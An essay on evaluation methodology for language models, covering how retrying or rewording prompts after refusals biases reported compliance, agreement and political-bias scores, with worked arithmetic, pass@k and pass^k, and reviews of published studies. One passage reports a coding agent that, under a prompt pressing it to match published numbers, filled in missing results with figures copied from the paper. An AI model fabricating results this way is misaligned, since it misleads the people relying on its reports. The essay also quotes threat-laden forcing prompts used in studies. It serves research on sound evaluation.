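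Real refusals are less evenly spread. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same verdict. The rest got the same verdict all 20 times, usually a refusal, and resending those would have changed nothing.

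Two models with the same refusal rate can end up with very different compliance rates after retries. Ten tries per item would raise measured compliance from 40% to 99.4% for a model that refuses every item six times in ten, but leave it at 40% for a model that always refuses the same 60% of items. Retries change the results most for borderline items. In one of Larsen's examples, a request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. If each new attempt had the same 3-in-20 chance of full compliance, an evaluator who tried ten times would have an 80% chance of getting the passage at least once and recording the request as one the model grants.

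Retrying the same prompt also shifts the overall result when refusal rates differ between items. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of 100 items 20% of the time, and answers "agree" in 70% of its answers to them. It refuses the other half 90% of the time, and answers "agree" in 40% of its answers. One attempt per item yields 45 answers on average, 67% of them "agree". Up to ten attempts per item yield about 83 answers, 58% of them "agree". This is closer to the 55% that a complete set of answers would give, because the retries recover missing items. Retrying the same prompt can therefore improve an estimate of the model's answers, provided the evaluator also reports the refusals.

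### Changing the wording

Retrying with a reworded prompt changes the question as well as the number of tries. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it agrees with 100 statements. Under wording A, the model answers 40 of them and agrees with 28 (70%). The evaluator sends the other 60 again under wording B, which presses harder for a choice. The model answers them all and agrees with 24 (40%). The evaluator then combines the answers to both wordings and reports 52% agreement.

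Neither wording produces 52%. The figure is an average of 70% and 40%, weighted by how often the model complied with A:

reported agreement = (compliance under A × agreement under A) + (refusals under A × agreement under B)

The weights depend on how often the model refuses A, not on its opinions. If a new safety filter raised refusals under A from 60% to 80%, reported agreement would fall to 46% even if the model answered both wordings the same way as before.

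This distortion does more damage when the evaluator compares two groups of items. Suppose a second group of statements draws only 10% refusals under wording A, with the same pattern of answers under each wording.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals under A | 60% | 10% |
| "Agree" among answers to A | 70% | 70% |
| "Agree" among answers to B | 40% | 40% |
| Reported after reworded retries | 52% | 67% |

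The model treats the two groups alike whenever it answers, but the retry rule creates a 15-point gap in the reported results. If the first group were statements about one religion and the second about another, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model agrees more readily with statements about the second. The size of the gap is the difference in refusal rates (50 points) multiplied by the difference between the wordings (30 points), so there is no gap if either is zero. Anyone defending reworded retries in a comparison therefore has to show that the groups were refused at the same rate or that the wordings produced the same answers.

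The evaluator can't tell from the retried data alone whether wording B affected the agreement rate. The evaluator used B only on the items that the model had refused under wording A, and those may be more contentious, so a low agreement rate under B could come from the wording or from the items. To separate the two, the evaluator would have to run B on all the items, including those the model had answered under A.

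*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much answers change when only the wording changes, using 25 models as judges of other text. The study gave each judge the same item under two wordings meant to ask for the same decision, and ran each prompt twice. In one pair, one prompt asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate". Subtracting the disagreement between identical prompts isolated the effect of the rewording. Claude Haiku gave the same true-or-false verdict every time on identical prompts and 95.6% of the time across wordings. When it rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% on identical prompts to 79.2% across wordings.

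Averaged over the judges, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points on factual statements and 18.1 points on coherence. Agreement also fell by 3.4 and 4.5 points on two other tasks, but the researchers could not establish that these losses exceeded the two points they considered meaningful. The coherence loss shrank to 7.4 points when they collapsed the five-point ratings into high and low, which suggests that rewording affects questionnaires with graded answers more than those with yes-or-no answers.

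These figures count individual verdicts that changed. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so a mild paraphrase would normally cause a smaller difference than the 30 points between A and B in the example. But the wordings in *JudgeSense* were meant to be equivalent. A rewording that overcomes a refusal usually adds something, such as an order to choose, a claim about who is asking or a fictional setting, and these additions can be expected to change the answers.

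Even in this mundane work, Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the requests to say which of two passages on COVID-19 research better fitted a topic. If a researcher had reworded only those requests, about a quarter of Sonnet's judgments would have answered a different prompt from the rest.

### When pressure removes a correct refusal

Sometimes a refusal or failure is the correct result. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce the results of published studies from the studies' data and code. In 10 of the 221 tasks, essential data or code was missing, so the correct response was to report that the result could not be reproduced.

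Codex failed to produce an answer on 17.8% of all tasks when it had only the data and code, and on 12.2% when the researchers attached the published paper. The failure rate fell to 0.5% when they also told the agent to explore other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones. Accuracy over all tasks also rose, from 65.4% with the paper alone to 74.1%. An evaluator would conclude from these numbers that the new prompt had fixed a problem.

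On the ten impossible tasks, however, Codex's rate of correct "cannot be reproduced" reports fell from 90% to 60%. It filled in missing results with numbers taken from the paper. The prompt that made Codex persist through software errors also made it invent results when it should have stopped. The evidence is thin because it comes from only 30 attempts, three on each task.

Claude Code correctly identified all ten impossible tasks when it had only the data and code. It identified 63.3% of them with the paper attached and no pressure, and 70% under the pressing prompt. The drop came from access to the published numbers, and the extra instruction didn't add to it. When a retry changes two things at once, as many do, an evaluator can't tell which of them mattered.

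Pressure can also change a model's conclusion with little change to the analysis behind it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had the two agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did 20 separate runs under neutral instructions, and Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of its runs. When the researchers told it to look for supporting findings, the share rose to 90%, although its statistical estimates hardly changed. Few evaluators would put so blunt an instruction in a retry, but many evaluations record only a one-word verdict, which is the part of the output that the prompt changed in this experiment.

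### Retrying failed tasks

The arithmetic for failed tasks is the same as for refusals. If a model succeeds 30% of the time on each attempt, it solves 300 of 1,000 tasks on the first try. When the evaluator reruns the 700 failures, the model solves another 210, and a third round on the remaining 490 adds 147. The total is 657, or 65.7%, more than double the model's success rate on a single attempt.

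A model that succeeds half the time but gets only one attempt at each task would score 50% and appear weaker than a competitor whose failures were retried. On a multiple-choice test with four options, even blind guessing would score 58% instead of 25% if the evaluator allowed up to three attempts at each question. The evaluator uses the answer key to decide when to stop, which ordinary users can't do because they don't have one.

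Counting repeated attempts is legitimate if readers know about it, and researchers have two standard measures for the purpose. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Pass^k*, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents, is the probability that all k succeed. For an item on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
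- pass^k = p^k

| Success rate per attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |

Pass@k suits tasks where a successful attempt can be identified, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. When every failure does harm, as with customer refunds, pass^k is more suitable, because a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by the two runs in which the agent would have handled it properly.

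An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. With n attempts at an item and c successes, the usual estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The first formula gives the share of all sets of k attempts that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, there are 120 sets of three. Of these, 35 contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%. Only one set contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%. These estimates differ from the 65.7% and 2.7% in the table because 3 successes in 10 is a small sample, which could have come from a true rate above or below 30%. Over many such samples, the errors average out.

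The evaluator computes the estimates for each item and then averages them over all items. Pooling the attempts first would hide differences in success rate between items. Suppose one model always solves one of two items and never solves the other, while a second model solves each item half the time. Both succeed on half of all attempts, but the first has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 50%, while the second has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a wide gap between the two measures as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. It also criticizes papers for too often basing a success rate on a single run and too rarely reporting how many runs they used.

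An item with no successes gets an estimate of zero however large k is, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true probability may still be above zero. A model that solves an item one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

These measures differ from an unreported retry because the evaluator sets the same k for every item and model, keeps all the attempts, and puts k in the name of the score. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times, whether or not the first run succeeded, and counted crashes and server errors as failed attempts. The paper states this rule and applies it to every model, though some readers may find it harsh.

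The 99.4% at the start of this argument is also valid if it is reported as the probability that the model complies at least once in ten attempts. That probability matters to a safety tester because an attacker can also try ten times. The figure is wrong if the evaluator calls it a compliance rate. The formulas also assume that all k attempts use the same prompt. If the second and third attempts use new wordings, p changes between them, and calling the result pass@3 would mislead anyone who compared it with another model's.

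### Choosing which results to run again

Retrying biases a result when evaluators look for reasons to re-run a comparison only after an outcome they dislike. Suppose two models are equally good, each winning half of all comparisons, and an evaluator hopes the first will win. Whenever it loses, the evaluator notices an odd refusal or a slow server and runs the comparison again, up to three runs in total. The favoured model then has an 87.5% chance of winning. The result is biased even if every run is faultless and every reason for re-running is true.

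Statistical tests can have the same problem. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. Someone who tries ten wordings, with an independent test for each, has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one false positive. A researcher who stops at the first significant result may never know how many more wordings would have failed.

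Statisticians call this practice p-hacking. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) propose the name "PARKing", for prompt adjustments to reach known outcomes, and want researchers to record the whole process that led to the final prompt. They would prefer that researchers avoid language models altogether in most data analysis.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested how easily a change of set-up can create a false effect. In one task, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews as human- or AI-written. All the reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to chatbots, so the researchers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of them AI-written under any of eight set-ups when it received them one at a time, but labelled between 11% and 13% AI-written when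 it received them in batches of ten. A researcher who wanted to claim that AI-written reviews were common could have reported the batch result and still described the method accurately.

The results of the second task were less alarming. Models compared two days of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories, and the second day was the correct answer about 50% of the time. The researchers counted 44 results of 53% or more as successful hacks, but they also calculated that a result from 100 diary pairs would have to reach 59% to be significant. Only two combinations of model and set-up reached 59%, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose unreadable replies had shrunk the sample. So the 40% figure for ten independent tests can be much too high when every test reuses the same items and the model judges them well.

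Most of the false effects were also specific to one combination of model and set-up. When the researchers applied the same set-up to the next model released, the effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second.

The more prompts a researcher tries, the more likely it is that at least one will produce a false result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several paraphrased prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68.3% of those where a real effect existed, at least one combination reversed its direction.

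These numbers describe what someone could do by deliberately cheating. Baumann and colleagues also estimated how often an honest researcher would reach a wrong conclusion after picking one reasonable set-up, and found a rate of about 31% even for the best models in the study. Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of these accidental errors, far less than the task did. The 94.4% rate of false effects is therefore probably higher than someone could reach by changing only the wording with a single model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones made fewer of these errors.

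### How many choices are there?

Wording is one of many things an evaluator can adjust after seeing a result. Vaccaro lists 31 choices under seven headings, from selecting the model to reporting results. Four concern how to handle replies: how to interpret them, which count as valid, what to do with refusals, and when to query again. Subtler choices include giving one experimental condition a larger limit on output or tool use than another.

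An evaluator with five wordings, four ways of treating refusals and three retry limits can choose from 60 procedures without changing the model or the statistics. A published paper usually describes only one, and readers can't tell whether the evaluator tried the others.

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can matter. It tested for *anchoring*, the tendency of people to pull an estimate towards a number they have just seen. For example, someone asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess a greater length than someone asked whether it is longer than 500. The simulation used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme values, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment.

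On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and human subjects typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who chose which versions to publish could report that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. The researcher could also pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

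Some of the variation in the simulation may not be arbitrary, because some versions ask different questions or use more extreme anchors, and a genuine anchoring effect could well depend on both. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models really anchor. The illustration matters because a reader who saw only one version would not know how different the neighbouring ones were.

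### If every wording is arbitrary, why keep the first?

A critic could reply that wording A has no special authority, because it is just the one somebody happened to write first. If wording B gets an answer to every item, it may be the better instrument, and an evaluator who sticks with A on principle is just being stubborn.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, re-examined a published study that had used a language model to imitate survey respondents. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the patterns in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. In a separate test of 252 set-ups, those that did well by one standard often did badly by another, so the researcher had no obviously correct choice at the start.

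But the false 15-point gap between the two groups of statements appears only when the model's response to one wording decides which statements get the other. An evaluator who used B for everything would have found 40% agreement in both groups. One who used A for everything would have found 70% agreement among the answers in both groups, with refusal rates of 60% and 10%. Either report would be accurate for its wording, and someone could reasonably prefer B.

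The way to deal with arbitrary wordings is to choose several in advance, run each on every item, and report all the results. In the example, this would show that the wording shifts agreement by 30 points, that the groups don't differ in their answers, and that they differ greatly in refusals under wording A. Retrying with reworded prompts hid all three facts, even though it used the same two prompts. Vaccaro responds similarly to the objection that any single design is arbitrary, proposing that researchers can commit beforehand to a whole set of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results.

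*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how much refusals of biology research questions depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question. The main test used one short system prompt, and the researchers fixed four alternatives before running them. The first left out the system prompt, the second gave the model the role of a careful senior researcher, the third vouched for the user's credentials, and the fourth told the model to refuse when in doubt. Five models each answered 36 questions five times under every alternative.

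The two Anthropic models' refusal rates varied by no more than 6.7 percentage points across the four system prompts. The other three models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of the instruction to refuse when in doubt. Most of the Anthropic refusals came from the provider's filter, which probably explains why the system prompt made so little difference. If the researchers had reworded only the refused questions until a model complied, they would have missed this difference between refusals by the filter and refusals by the models.

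The researchers made one decision after seeing the data, which was to drop the "non-responsive" category from their definition of a refusal. One of the three models judging the replies had put 58.1% of them in that category, including long technical answers. The researchers disclosed the change, explained the fault, and also published the figures under the old definition, so readers can check how the change affected the results.

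Even with a fixed set of wordings, the average result depends on which wordings the researchers chose. If Weidener and colleagues had published only an average over their four alternatives, the one restrictive instruction would have raised it, and a second such instruction would have raised it further. Reporting the result for each wording separately avoids this problem.

Publishing the code is a weaker safeguard. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), an early paper on using models as experimental subjects, warned that such experiments were easy to "prompt hack". It recommended testing many variations of each prompt and making all the code public, so that anyone could repeat the work for a few dollars. Vaccaro agrees that code should be public but points out that it reproduces only the final version of an experiment and omits the wordings the researcher tried and abandoned.

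Running every wording on every item costs more than retrying only the refusals. The difference is trivial for short questions, but a set of agent tasks that each take hours could become several times as expensive. In that case, the evaluator can test the extra wordings on a sample of items, as Weidener and colleagues did with 36 of their 141 questions. The sample must include items the model answered the first time, or it will have the same flaw as retrying only the refusals.

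Elicitation is different because its purpose is to measure the best result over many wordings. That result still depends on how hard the tester tried, so comparing two models is fair only if the tester tries the same number of wordings and puts in the same effort on both.

A retry rule can depend on how a run went without favouring a particular result. When a reply was unreadable, Thomas and colleagues sent the same prompt once more with the same settings, and they dropped the item if the second reply was unreadable too. They set this rule beforehand, and it did not depend on which label would have helped their case. A faulty prompt or a crashed server can also justify another run, but an evaluator who finds a fault in the prompt has to correct it for every item, including those where the faulty version produced the answer they wanted.

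## What happened when researchers pressed models to answer questionnaires?

Researchers who gave political questionnaires to chat models in 2023 and early 2024 routinely ran into refusals. People taking such a questionnaire agree or disagree with a list of statements, and their answers determine their position on a political scale. The models often replied that they had no political opinions, which researchers could not score. Most researchers then pressed the models to choose.

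### Eleven tests and up to ten retries

Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chat models 11 political tests, running each test ten times per model. For every question, Rozado's software drew an opening phrase and a closing phrase at random from prepared lists. The closing phrase, such as "I select the answer:", nudged the model towards one of the allowed answers. GPT-3.5 then read each reply and either matched it to an allowed answer or marked it invalid.

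After an invalid reply, the software retried the question up to ten times. If every attempt failed, it left the question blank, or picked an answer at random on the three tests that don't accept blanks. It picked random answers only 105 times in 96,240 questions, about 0.1%. That count leaves out any blanks on the other eight tests, but it suggests the retries nearly always produced an answer. Most of the tests placed the chat models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which rated most of them as centrists.

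Rozado found that, on average, 11% of a model's responses to the questionnaires were invalid. The rate was below 1% for a version of Google's Gemini and 33% for GPT-4, which often responded that it had no political preferences. Rozado published these rates, but the political scores don't reflect them, so the charts don't show that GPT-4 gave far more invalid responses than Gemini.

The retries also obscured how often GPT-4 refused in the first place. Rozado calculated the 33% from all its responses, including retries. GPT-4 would have reached roughly that rate if it had declined the same 5% of questions on every attempt and answered the rest on the first, or if it had declined half of the questions once and answered them on the second attempt. A refusal rate for first attempts would have distinguished a model that consistently refuses a few questions from one that refuses many political questions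 at first but answers when asked again.

This procedure was milder than rewording a prompt until the model complies, because the software chose its phrases at random and didn't make them more forceful after a refusal. Rozado doesn't say whether a retry kept the same phrases or drew new ones. If it drew new ones, the results for models that often refused would over-represent the phrases that worked best on those models.

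Rozado also repeated the experiment without the suffix, at a lower temperature and with longer replies allowed. Invalid responses rose to an average of 20%, with minimal effect on the chat models' political results. This is good evidence that the suffix did not create the left-leaning scores, but weaker evidence about the retries, because Rozado doesn't give results from first attempts alone. The rate of invalid responses had a standard deviation of 22 points across models, so some models' rates must have been far above 20%.

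Rozado also tested five base models, which had been trained only to continue text and not to chat. About 42% of their responses were invalid, and many of the others were incoherent. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, the automated matching agreed with the human reading only 56% of the time. The base models scored near the political centre, about where random answers would have put them, and Rozado called the results inconclusive. A reader who saw only the scores could have mistaken this noise for moderate political views.

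### What models did without pressure

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues challenged the practice of forcing models to answer. They reviewed 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 papers used prompts designed to make the model pick exactly one answer, and some didn't publish the wording. One described its forcing prompt as a way to let the model show its "inherent biases".

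Röttger and colleagues gave the 62 statements to ten models in January 2024. They first listed the four options without insisting on a choice, then tried four prompts meant to force one. In the mildest, they told the model to answer only with the label. In the harshest, they added that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't pick an option.

| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of the forcing prompts |
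|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or no valid answers under any of them |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None for one, 1 of 62 for the other | At least 80.6% valid |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions but not with the threats |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under all four |

Even the most compliant model left about a quarter of the statements without a valid answer when the prompt didn't press for one. The threats also got fewer valid answers from Llama 2, so more pressure does not always produce more data. An evaluator who kept increasing the pressure to make each model comply would have used different prompts for different models and still gotten almost no valid answers from GPT-4.

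GPT-4's resistance is hard to reconcile with the other study, in which two thirds of its responses were valid. The two studies used different tests, prompts and definitions of a valid answer. Rozado used GPT-3.5 to identify which allowed answer, if any, a long reply amounted to. Röttger and colleagues used phrase matching, so a reply that began "I cannot hold opinions" but went on to favour higher taxes might count as an answer only in Rozado's study.

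The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies from the unforced test. The model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion in 95% of them, but refused to provide any answer in only 6%. It gave arguments for both sides in 63% and argued for one side in 22%. Most of the invalid replies would have been reasonable answers to a person who wanted to understand the issue. The one-sided replies may even have contained the political lean that the questionnaire was designed to measure, in a form its scoring could not use.

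### Does the position depend on the wording?

Röttger and colleagues also tried ten paraphrases of the opening question on the two models that had answered most often under pressure, keeping the forcing prompt about losing a job the same throughout. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of a statement, instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, on scales that run from −10 to 10. The largest shift for each model exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some paraphrases and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did the same with 14. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

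When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear stance, the two models reversed their majority answer on about a third of the statements. Every reversal went from agreeing to disagreeing, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had encouraged them to agree. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 25 social statements on the test for which agreement is the right-wing answer and only 10 for which it is the left-wing one, so a model that tends to agree would look more authoritarian on the test than in its essays. Röttger and colleagues found this pattern in both models.

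Rozado objected to the comparison with a spinning arrow because a model's score typically varied by only about 8% when it retook a test, even with random phrases around the questions.

Both findings can be true. Rozado's software drew new phrases for each question, so every run mixed many wordings and their effects largely cancelled out. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for a whole test, so its effect accumulated over 62 statements. Stable scores across Rozado's runs show that the average over those phrases is reliable, but not that each phrase alone would give the same result. The evidence favors Rozado on direction, since the paraphrases changed how far left the models scored but not which side they were on.

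Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, ran a more formal test of the effect of prompt wording on four small open models. The choice among ten prompts significantly affected the economic scores, while technical settings such as temperature had little effect. Further training also shifted most models' scores, even when the training text was unrelated to politics.

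Kamal and colleagues planned 2,880 runs of the test but kept 2,693, because some of the retrained models couldn't answer every question and the researchers discarded any incomplete run. One missing answer could remove 61 usable ones. Only 6.5% of runs were lost, but these came from the retrained models, which were the ones under study. The researchers disclose this in a footnote.

Wording also affects newer models' answers. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, swapped politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", without changing the underlying question. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Loaded terms are a stronger test than neutral paraphrases, so the closed models look fairly steady. Still, an evaluator who rewords a political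 question after a refusal should avoid changing its vocabulary.

### Does a forced answer reveal anything?

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model would not pick a side by default, the side it picks under pressure doesn't justify conclusions about the model. This is convincing if the aim is to describe what users see. Someone who asks about taxes and gets arguments for both sides never sees which side the model would have picked if pressed.

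The argument is weaker if researchers are looking for a tendency that could appear elsewhere, such as in the facts a model selects for an essay. A forced answer might reveal a leaning that the model's usual disclaimer hides. The evidence from later studies is mixed.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. The researchers asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then to choose an action in concrete dilemmas where such values conflict. They used each set of choices to rank 16 values, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and a correlation of about 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

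When they forced a choice in both parts, the correlation for one large Llama model was about 0.2. When they let the models reply "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and left those replies out of the ranking, that model's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most others improved too. The abstract choices that models made only when forced seem to have been mostly noise, as Röttger and colleagues would expect. Many choices were of this kind, since the models took a neutral option on 48% to 100% of the abstract questions when they could.

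But the models in that comparison still had to choose an option in each dilemma, and their voluntary preferences predicted those choices well. When the researchers also allowed neutral replies to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained to build a reliable ranking. Forcing a choice therefore added noise on abstract questions but recovered useful information on concrete ones. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure neutrality rather than discard it.

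Forcing models to answer may also affect averages less than single answers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added options such as "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias. Models chose these options, but their measured preferences rarely moved by more than 5 percentage points. The answers they still gave were about as skewed as the forced ones, so a model's willingness to abstain was weak evidence that it was unbiased.

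A model's questionnaire answers may still not predict its other political choices. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared nine leading models' positions on a Swiss voter questionnaire with their votes in 48 real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire and clustered around the centre on the referendums. The correlation between the two was −0.25, so the models furthest to the left on the questionnaire were no more likely to vote left on the referendums. With only nine models, the study could have missed a moderate positive relationship. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whichever side had put them forward, which looks more like resistance to change than ideology.

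Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, accepted that multiple-choice tests poorly reflect ordinary use and added three measures based on free text. The first compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress. The others rated the political lean of the models' policy recommendations and the tone of their comments on 290 public figures. Rozado then averaged these measures with the results of three political tests. Chat models generally leaned left on all three measures and on the tests.

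This is the best reply to the claim that forcing models to choose produced the original finding, because a model can write a policy recommendation without picking an option. It supports the direction of the lean more than its size, since the free-text measures also have weaknesses. For example, phrases that Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. The political tests still used suffixes to encourage a choice. The report describes how GPT-3.5 identified invalid answers but not how many there were, so it gives less information on this point than the 2024 article did.

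### Repair prompts

A non-answer to a questionnaire can also be a formatting error, and some researchers correct these automatically. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) showed eight open models a word such as "dog" and a list of up to 16 others, and asked for the two most closely related. If a model chose a word that wasn't on the list or broke the format, the software sent a *repair prompt*, which repeated the rules and told the model that its last answer was invalid. If that failed, the software tried up to five more times with some randomness in the output.

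Before any repair, 62.3% to 96.9% of answers followed the rules, depending on the model. After repair, the rate exceeded 96% for seven of the eight models, while Mistral 7B's rose only from 81.8% to 86.8%. The researchers analysed only the answers that complied.

Re-prompting a model that names three words instead of two is easier to defend than pressing it for a political opinion, because the model has not declined to take a position. The repair prompt also doesn't hint at which words to choose. But it affected some models much more than others. For a model called rnj-1, compliance rose from 62.3% to 99.0%, so about 37% of its usable answers came from a repair or a retry. For Microsoft's phi-4, the share was about 2%. If the scolding in the repair prompt changes which words a model picks, it would change rnj-1's results far more than phi-4's.

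Schiekiera and colleagues publish the rates before and after repair for every model, which is what makes this calculation possible.

### Evaluations that score the refusal

By late 2025, two large developers had moved away from questionnaires when testing their own models for political bias, and both treated refusals as results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 open-ended questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades each reply for five kinds of bias, including "political refusals", where the tested model declines a political question without a valid reason. OpenAI found these to be rare.

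A second kind of bias on the list is presenting political opinions as the model's own, which a forced-choice questionnaire requires the model to do. A model that always says "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" and then sets out both sides would fail the Political Compass Test for lack of valid answers but do well on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's rules also determine which refusals count as justified, so a model with a low score for political refusals may still refuse some questions.

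Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for two essays on healthcare, one from each party's side. It separately measures whether the model helps both sides equally well, how often it acknowledges opposing views, and how often it refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Llama 4 refused 9%, and Grok 4 refused almost none.

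Paired prompts matter because a refusal rate alone can't reveal a double standard. A model that refused 5% of requests might refuse only conservative ones. In a paired test, writing an essay for one side and refusing the other should lower the model's score for even-handedness. Vague replies are harder to grade. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 differed as graders partly because Claude placed more weight on whether both sides received answers of comparable substance, so Claude could give lower scores to replies that merely called an issue complex.

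These low refusal rates depend on what counts as a refusal. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) counted a reply as a refusal whenever the model declined to give its own view, even if it gave a balanced summary of both sides. By that definition, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92% of the time on abortion. Timoneda's models and questions differ from Anthropic's, but the definition probably explains most of the gap. Anthropic trains Claude to discuss abortion without taking sides, so Timoneda's count of refusals includes replies that the company considers good behaviour.

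In every conversation, Timoneda also had a simulated user ask the question and then press twice for a direct answer, whatever the model had said first. Timoneda recorded the three replies separately. Because the pressure was always the same, it could not by itself create a difference between liberal and conservative users, as retrying only the refusals could have. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position on abortion in all 900 of its replies, even when pressed.

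### When is it defensible to force a choice?

The case for forcing an answer is clearest when a model's job requires a choice. Suppose a news site uses a model to label articles "left", "right" or "neutral", and its software accepts nothing else. An evaluator who lets the model write a paragraph about the difficulty of political labels would be testing something the site never uses. Röttger and colleagues recommend evaluations that match likely use, which here favours forcing a choice.

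Forcing an answer also does little harm on tasks that models seldom decline. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested prompts that demanded an answer with varying strictness. A Llama 2 model asked to judge whether texts were offensive refused 74% of the time under the loosest prompt, and several other models also refused more under that prompt than under stricter ones. Strictness made little difference when the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Those models are old, but an evaluator can repeat the check on a current one with a few dozen items.

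A researcher looking for hidden preferences also has a reasonable case for forcing an answer, provided the claim stays conditional. A forced answer can support the conclusion that the model favours higher taxes when it must choose, but claiming that it favours higher taxes in general requires free-text evidence.

In all these cases, the evaluator should require a choice on every item from the first attempt, because non-answers often cluster in one part of an experiment. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku failed to respond only under the conditions meant to push it towards a partisan conclusion, while Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to respond when the prompt gave no motivation at all. Retrying only the non-answers with a stronger prompt would have pressed the two models in different experimental conditions.

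Readers need to know the exact forcing prompt, what share of items each model answered without it, how many answers came from retries, and whether the result changes when those answers are left out. An evaluator might write, "The model agreed with 40 of 62 statements when told to choose, and took a position on 28 without that instruction." Getting the second number requires running the questionnaire again without the forcing prompt, which takes minutes for 62 short questions.

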